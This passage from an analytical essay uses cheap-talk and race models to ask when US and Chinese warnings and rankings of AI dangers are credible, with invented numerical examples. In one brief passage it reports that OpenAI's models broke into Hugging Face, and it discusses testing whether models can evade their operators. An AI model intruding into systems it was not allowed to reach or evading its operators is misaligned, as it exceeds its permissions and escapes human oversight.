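An earlier section showed that a speaker with no bias on the shared issue behaves as if it had a bias of kr/2, half of what it gains on the contested issue when the listener's estimate rises by one unit. Suppose the speaker's private estimate of the danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the worst possible error about it gives the speaker a loss of 1. The gains and losses below are invented.

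Suppose that raising the listener's estimate of the danger from 0 to 1 would slow the listener enough to be worth 0.6 to the speaker. The speaker then has a bias of 0.3, which is above the threshold of 1/4, so the listener learns nothing from its warning. If the warning also exposes the speaker's progress, and the speaker loses 0.4 as a result, the net gain is 0.2 and the bias is 0.1. The speaker can then credibly say whether the danger is above 3/10.

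If the warning exposes the speaker's progress without slowing the listener, the speaker has a bias of 0.2 towards playing the danger down. It can then credibly say only whether the danger is above 9/10. It will seldom say that it is, but when it does, the listener learns that the danger is extreme.

A government that admits a specific failure in its own systems is therefore more believable than one that warns about AI in general. The admission reveals more about the speaker and gives the listener less reason to slow down everywhere. A general warning such as "AI must always stay under human control" reveals nothing about the speaker's own country.

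Two opposite temptations cancel only if they are about equally strong, and the listener must know roughly how strong each one is. Washington and Beijing would have to guess. The speaker may also not know how the listener will react, but that uncertainty can make honesty easier, as it did in the river example.

### Races in which competitors hide what they can do

Economists and political scientists have modelled technology races with private information, but that information is usually about capability, and the players do not exchange warnings. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states have research capabilities drawn at random from the same range, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The state with better performance is more likely to win, and a small lead improves its chances more when the race is more "decisive". The winner's choice of safety determines the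 chance of a disaster.

The model covers three cases, in which each state knows neither capability, only its own, or both. The race is never more dangerous when neither state knows its own capability than when each knows only its own. Publishing both capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. In the main simulations, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above that.

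The effect of closeness is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know both capabilities. The leader then sets its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1, to the capability gap divided by η, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. If η is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

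Geopolitechs cites estimates that Chinese models trail by about six to eight months. If the race is decisive and the gap is small, even a sincere warning that also showed how close the two countries are could make both less careful.

States also react to cheap talk. In October 1957 Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the arms race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared the truth.

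Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad a disaster would be for them. A state that fears disaster less spends less on safety, and its rival responds by spending less too. So a state that convinced its rival that it feared disaster would face a more careful rival. It would usually gain from this, because a careful rival is slower and, if it wins anyway, less likely to cause a disaster. A reckless state would therefore claim to be afraid as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research, so their model has no messages and can't test this.

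Fudenberg and Koh ask how long a competitor can hide its progress before cooperation breaks down. In this version, each company's newest system stays secret for a fixed lag L before release. A company that cheats on the pacing gains ground until its rival notices and starts to race. When the risk above the safety threshold is a constant λ, the comparison reduces to a short formula. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, values they use in one of their illustrations, pacing is worth 0.4 and cheating is worth

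1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) · [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]

which rises with L. (Here α and β measure how much a company's own progress raises its profits and its rival's lowers them, r is the discount rate and g the speed of safety research.) Pacing survives as long as cheating is worth no more than 0.4:

| Risk λ | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
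| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

The unit of time is arbitrary, but the longest lag at which pacing still works grows about sevenfold as the risk rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Whether pacing works therefore depends heavily on what the companies believe about the danger, and in the model both already know it. If only one company knew the danger, λ, it would want its rival to think λ was high even while it planned to cheat.

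*Racing to Ruin* (2026) concludes that when the risk is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition. Each needs a quicker way to see what its rival is doing, which assurances can't provide.

### Other speakers who know the same facts

A listener that cannot trust its rival may be able to compare the rival's word with someone else's. Battaglini's result requires two speakers who know the same facts, cannot enforce a secret deal with each other, and have biases that the listener knows and that point in different directions.

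Suppose Beijing wants to know how dangerous and how advanced American systems are. Washington wants China to fall behind, so its bias concerns the race. An American safety researcher might want more caution than Beijing thinks necessary, so the researcher's bias concerns safety. By Battaglini's method, Beijing should ask Washington about the danger and the safety researcher about the progress. Washington could not then gain in the race by exaggerating the danger, because Beijing would rely on the researcher to judge American progress. This works only if Beijing can adjust its safety measures without slowing down.

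The method breaks down because most researchers who are free to talk to Beijing don't know what is inside unreleased American systems, and the people who do know usually work for the companies. Employees sometimes dissent. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September in protest at risks the researcher considered reckless. A departing employee can know as much as the company and want something different from it, which is close to what Battaglini requires. But such people are rare and don't speak on request.

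Companies know the most, and they speak against their commercial interest when they report their own failures. But Beijing doesn't treat them as independent of Washington. Yuyuantantian's complaint about an order that American companies help to define is in effect an accusation of collusion. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing thinks a company and its government both want China to fall behind, their biases lie on the same line, and Beijing learns nothing more by hearing from both about the dimension on which they disagree with China.

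For some incidents, the victim is a better second witness. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, both companies knew a good deal about what had happened. OpenAI has reason to make the intrusion look small, while Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has reason to stress the failings of closed ones. These interests are different and publicly known, so a government can compare the two accounts. This comes closest to meeting Battaglini's conditions, but only for damage that reached an outsider, since Hugging Face can't explain why the models did it.

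Government safety institutes can test models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 without relying on the developer's claims, because anyone can download its weights. But according to Geopolitechs, the center concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese experts are wary of joint tests because the institutes that measure danger also measure which country is ahead. These experts regard inspection of a model's inner workings as a red line, but promises based only on its outward behaviour are hard to verify.

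Beijing can avoid this problem by asking the Shanghai AI Lab whether Anthropic's findings are plausible, since the lab has no interest in slowing China down for America's benefit. The similar results that Carnegie reports are therefore better evidence for Beijing than any American statement. But those results concern properties that advanced models share. A Chinese lab can't confirm an incident inside an American company, so a warning about a specific secret system still depends on the word of the people who saw it.

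Scientists in both countries can speak about the general danger, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development. But most of them lean towards more caution, so a government that suspects them of exaggerating can't use one signatory's statement to correct another's, however many sign.

Third states with access to secret American systems tend to be American allies, whose interests in the race are close to Washington's, and those that Beijing might regard as neutral have little access. After Mythos appeared, Singapore told operators of critical infrastructure to reassess their defences, but it was reacting to a model it had not built. A neutral body would need access to both American and Chinese laboratories before its statements could add anything, and each government would have to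 let an outsider see its most valuable systems.

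## Can states credibly rank their AI priorities?

The case for believing a warning about loss of control assumed that Washington and Beijing want similar things from each other on safety. A ranking of dangers can be believable without that assumption. Suppose Beijing wants American companies to take every possible precaution against both AI systems that escape control and criminals who use AI. If it tells Washington that escaping systems worry it more, it weakens its case for precautions against criminals. Calling both dangers urgent would weaken neither case, so Washington would learn nothing from it.

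This is Chakraborty and Harbaugh's argument about comparative cheap talk, applied to AI. It has four premises:

1. The listener will change what it does on at least two issues.
2. The speaker's stakes in those issues are similar enough that it has no standing favourite.
3. No single issue matters so much that it would come first whatever the facts were.
4. The listener does not take advantage of the speaker on the issue that the speaker ranked lower.

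The two governments can disagree completely about how much restraint is right, as long as they agree that a more serious danger deserves a stronger response. They agree on this for some pairs of issues but not for others.

### Loss of control against misuse

A sincere ranking has to include what the speaker would give up. A Chinese official might say, "If your companies can run only one thorough test before their next releases, we would rather they test whether a model can evade its operators than whether it can help someone build a weapon."

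Beijing has evidence that Washington lacks about which AI danger is worse, such as what Chinese laboratories have seen in their unreleased models and what Chinese police know about groups that misuse AI. American models and criminals may behave similarly, so both governments would want America to do more about the worse danger, and the ranking model applies.

The race still gives each government a reason to lie. Precautions against loss of control fall mainly on the companies with the most advanced models, most of which are American. Precautions against misuse fall hardest on open-weight models, which China promotes, because a developer cannot cut off a user or take back a model once people have downloaded it. So Beijing is tempted to rank loss of control first and Washington is tempted to rank misuse first, whatever they know about the risks.

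An invented example shows how much a ranking can convey despite this. Suppose loss of control and misuse each have a seriousness between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and neither related to the other. Suppose also that full precautions would delay American companies by an amount worth 0.40 to Beijing for loss of control and 0.25 for misuse, and that Washington loses whatever Beijing gains. Beijing's bias is then 0.40 on loss of control and 0.25 on misuse. Neither is below the threshold of 0.25, so a warning about either danger alone would convey nothing.

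A ranking does convey some information, because the two biases differ by only 0.15. In equilibrium, Beijing says "misuse" when misuse is more serious than loss of control by at least 0.37, and "loss of control" otherwise.

| What Beijing says is worse | How often it says so | Washington's estimate for loss of control | Washington's estimate for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
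| Loss of control | 80% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Misuse | 20% | 0.21 | 0.79 |

When Beijing says "loss of control", Washington hardly reacts, since Beijing would say that in most situations. Washington reacts strongly to "misuse", because Beijing gives up some American delay by saying it. When Washington is the speaker, Beijing reacts strongly to "loss of control" instead.

Most of what the two governments said in 2026 was of the weak kind. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations in Beijing in May discussed a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, which is the danger one would expect Washington to stress. In November, according to Xinhua, Xi asked for AI to stay under human control and named no other specific danger, as one would expect from Beijing.

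Bessent came closer to the strong message that month when he spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But he listed this alongside testing models before release and a channel for alerts, without ranking any of them first (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, Xi had also asked for joint work on both misuse and human control. Neither government has publicly told the other which of the two it would postpone.

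### A safety channel against access to chips

The other pair is a well-run channel for reporting AI incidents and looser American controls on chip exports. Beijing might sincerely rank the channel first by saying, "We would rather have your engineers on the incident line than another chip licence."

The ranking model does not fit chips, because the two governments do not agree that a greater need deserves a stronger response. The more China needs advanced chips, the more Washington gains in the race by withholding them. Admitting a great need would show Washington where the controls hurt, so Beijing has a reason to play the need down. An outsider can't easily tell whether Beijing turned away most of its H200 chips because China can do without them or because it wants the controls to look pointless.

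Beijing also has a reason to exaggerate the need. Washington might loosen its controls to stop Beijing from abandoning something Washington values, such as the trade truce, which Ng reports the two sides have extended until 10 January 2027. Trager's model of rivals who bargain over two issues fits this situation if the end of the truce takes the place of war. In the model, a state that would fight over only one issue does better to admit that than to claim it would fight over both. By the same reasoning, if Beijing would let the truce lapse over chips but not over the channel, it should say so.

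Beijing might threaten to let the truce lapse over chip controls or the incident channel even if it would not do so over either. In Trager's model, when the other side is firm, bluffers make the demand that is most likely to succeed. Washington proposed the incident channel, so a bluffer could obtain it easily. Chip concessions would be harder to win, since Washington tightened its controls three days before the November summit. A Chinese threat over chips would therefore be more convincing than one over the channel.

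The opposite statement, that the channel matters more to Beijing than chips, is harder to believe, because it may bring Beijing nothing. Suppose that Beijing values a well-staffed channel at v and looser chip controls at h. Saying "the channel comes first" raises the chance of a well-staffed channel from 30% to 80%, and lowers the chance of looser controls from 30% to 10%, since Washington no longer fears a walkout over chips. The statement benefits Beijing if

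0.5v > 0.2h

or whenever v is more than 0.4h. Washington would learn that the channel matters a good deal to Beijing, but not that it matters more than chips. If Washington would staff the channel properly in any case, v drops out and Beijing can only lose by making the statement. A ranking of these two issues thus conveys information only if Washington makes its help on safety depend on the answer, which is a poor policy when both countries benefit from the help.

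Washington faces a similar problem when it is the speaker. If it followed Sebastian Mallaby's idea of loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact, it would in effect tell Beijing that it cares more about safety than about the controls. Beijing could then withhold cooperation on safety until it got more chips.

The Trump administration has avoided comparing AI safety with competition. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement to keep humans in military decisions, because that agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If both governments keep the two issues separate, a dispute over chips need not end the safety talks, but neither government can then learn what the other would give up for safety.

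It is also unclear whose ranking Beijing would be hearing. Bessent's Treasury leads the AI talks, but the Commerce Department writes the chip controls, so Bessent's statements about chips are weak evidence of what Commerce will do. He had spoken of differences between the two departments over those controls, but in November he played them down, saying that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions.

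### Priorities in readouts and agendas

Governments seldom state a ranking outright, so analysts often infer one from the published results of meetings.

| Document | Where AI appears | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House, November 2025 | Not among the opening items | Opens with fentanyl, rare earths and China's retaliation against chipmakers |
| White House, May 2026 | Nowhere | Trade and investment boards, aircraft, farm goods, rare earths |
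| China, September 2026 | Seventh of eight items | Iran, trade and drugs come earlier, and two giant pandas come last |
| China, November 2026 | After trade and law enforcement | Ends Xi's remarks with Taiwan |

On this evidence, both governments rank AI below trade. That is a little surprising, since Asia Times reported in July that the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda in September.

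The order of a list is weak evidence of a state's priorities, though. China's September list in Xinhua puts the two countries' alliance in the Second World War above tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, but nobody would conclude that the alliance matters more to Beijing today.

Omissions are no better a guide to a state's priorities. Taiwan does not appear in that list, and the White House left it out of its own list in May, although it reportedly featured prominently in the private talks (The Federal, *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*). At those talks, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could provoke "an extremely dangerous situation", according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Liu also notes that the White House named rare earths in May, while China, which had less reason to advertise a concession, left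 them out of its main readout.

Figures and dates are more informative than the order in which a government lists its priorities, because it can fail to meet them. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that after the September summit, China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The only such commitment on AI was the month of the next exchange. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, with a farm working group to follow, but neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the AI dialogue.

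This may show only that trade is easier. Ng quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who said that farm trade was relatively straightforward compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to "pick something relatively easy to start". The adviser in Che and colleagues' model similarly leans towards whichever project the decision maker is readier to accept. If negotiators put the easier issues first, an outsider cannot tell from the order which issues matter most.

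Warnings are more revealing, because a government that attaches one to every issue makes none of them credible. In China's November readout, Xi asked for more communication on trade and more coordination on AI, but he mentioned "major disruptions" to the relationship only over Taiwan. The readout attached no warning to chips, despite the new American controls. By Trager's reasoning, if Beijing had been willing to break off relations over chips, it would have had a reason to say so then. Xi may have said more in private, but the readout suggests that in November Beijing was not ready to risk the relationship over AI safety or chips.

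Washington learns almost nothing new when Beijing ranks Taiwan above AI, since any Chinese government would put Taiwan first. The same goes for the importance of the truce. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, judged that both governments put the truce first in May. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* adds that Iran was "clearly top of mind" for Trump. In the ranking model, issues this important should stay off the list. If Beijing has to rank Taiwan, human control of AI and biological weapons, only how it ranks the last two is worth hearing.

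The Trump administration has been more candid about priorities within AI. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Bessent told CNBC in May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance". By September, the United States was "open" to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). These statements are believable because they undercut any attempt to persuade China to be cautious.

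Experts from the two countries have revealed more about safety than the summits have. Chinese officials and companies often talk about content rules and copyright instead of catastrophic risks. This is fairly good evidence of what concerns them, because rules on either subject would not slow the leading American laboratories much, but it is weaker evidence of the Chinese government's own ranking. The specialists consulted by DigiChina, a Stanford project, for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were also watching semiconductors and Taiwan, alongside the new channels for dialogue.

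### Which narrow agendas would produce a ranking

Many analysts want the two governments to discuss a few dangers and leave the rest of their rivalry aside. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening on the most dangerous risks. A narrow agenda keeps chips and Taiwan out of the conversation, which satisfies the premise that no single issue far outweighs the others, but it needs more than one item for the states to have anything to rank.

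The protocol against non-state groups that the delegations discussed in May covers a single subject, so each government can call the problem urgent without giving anything up. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", Caixin, 2026) proposes that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is also a single subject, and it affects the pace of the race. Negotiators could draw out a ranking by splitting it into separate duties (testing for escape, testing for help with weapons, reporting results to a regulator) and asking each government which one it would want its rival to impose first.

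Bessent's agenda for the dialogue has several parts, but nothing in it requires either government to choose between them. The working groups that came out of the September summit could make comparison harder. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) value these groups because they could prevent disputes from escalating, but a group that deals with one subject hears only how important that subject is. Bessent and He Lifeng are better placed to compare because they discuss AI and trade in the same meetings, but the easiest comparison for them is between AI and tariffs, which are a poor match.

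The incident channel may offer the best opportunity for a credible ranking. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Those talks could include a ranking of incidents. Suppose each government has about 20 incidents a year and commits to describing exactly three of them to the other. If each incident's severity is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the three worst average 0.90 and the other 17 average 0.43. A government that wants its rival to take none of its failures seriously still has reason to choose the worst three, as long as its wish to play them down is equally strong for all 20, because the bias then cancels. The same is true of a government that wants to exaggerate its failures.

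The number of incidents each side describes has to be fixed. If each could describe up to three, a secretive government would describe none. Governments will probably also want to hide some incidents more than others, because some reveal how advanced a system is. They could therefore describe the worst incident among released models separately from the worst among unreleased ones. Emergencies would need their own rule, so that a government that has already described three incidents still reports a fourth disaster.

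### When military advantage outweighs everything

The gap between Beijing's two biases in the example was 0.15, and its ranking is credible as long as the gap is below 1/2. Both biases came from the value of delay in the race, so they grow as delay becomes more valuable. If the race mattered three and a third times as much to both governments, the biases would be 1.33 and 0.83, and the gap would reach 1/2. Beijing would then name loss of control regardless of what it knew. So a ranking that is credible in ordinary competition can stop being credible when both sides come to believe that AI will decide who dominates the other.

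It helps to compare similar precautions. Precautions against biological weapons and against attacks on power grids would slow mostly the same companies by similar amounts, so the biases on them would stay close even in a fierce race. If delays of 1.33 and 1.28 replace the two above, the gap is only 0.05. This works only for dangers that both countries want to reduce. If Beijing ranked H200 chips against computing power rented in overseas data centres, for example, Washington would use the ranking to decide which to restrict.

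### The level of trust stays hidden

A ranking of dangers, like the analyst's ranking of stocks, gives no information about a factor that affects all of them, and between rivals the most important such factor is trust. If Beijing thinks Washington will exploit every agreement, it will value a pact on misuse and a pact on loss of control less by the same proportion, so their order will not change. Even from an honest ranking, Washington cannot tell whether Beijing would sign either pact.

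A ranking can still help the two governments decide what to discuss first, and they can judge each other's willingness to act from what happens afterwards. Rankings are harder to interpret if distrust affects some issues more than others. The victim of an intrusion can confirm that it happened, but nobody outside a company can confirm what it tested before release. A suspicious government will therefore prefer incident reports, which it can check, to testing rules, even if it thinks testing matters more. Its rival may wrongly conclude that it considers testing less important.

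### Domestic audiences and private talk

A president who told Beijing that the safety channel mattered more than chip controls would face accusations of weakness at home. The risk was especially high in November 2026, after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. Domestic politics also raises the priority of other issues. Chen pointed out that a farm deal would benefit Trump after the Republican losses in the midterm elections. Trump's statement that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" may therefore have been better evidence of what American voters wanted than of how dangerous or valuable anything else on the agenda was.

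States can rank issues in private, as Kennedy did at Vienna. Voters can't punish an admission they never hear, and Trager's work on British diplomatic papers suggests that officials do draw conclusions from private messages. But the listener can publish what it hears, as China's foreign ministry did with Trump's private remarks on AI in September. An American official who privately called chips the lesser issue would have to expect the same.

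A low-level or unofficial meeting offers some protection, since a government can disown what its experts say. But former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about Chinese vulnerabilities, and a Chinese expert who knows this has reason not to say which danger his own laboratories are least able to handle. He could still rank dangers that neither country has solved.
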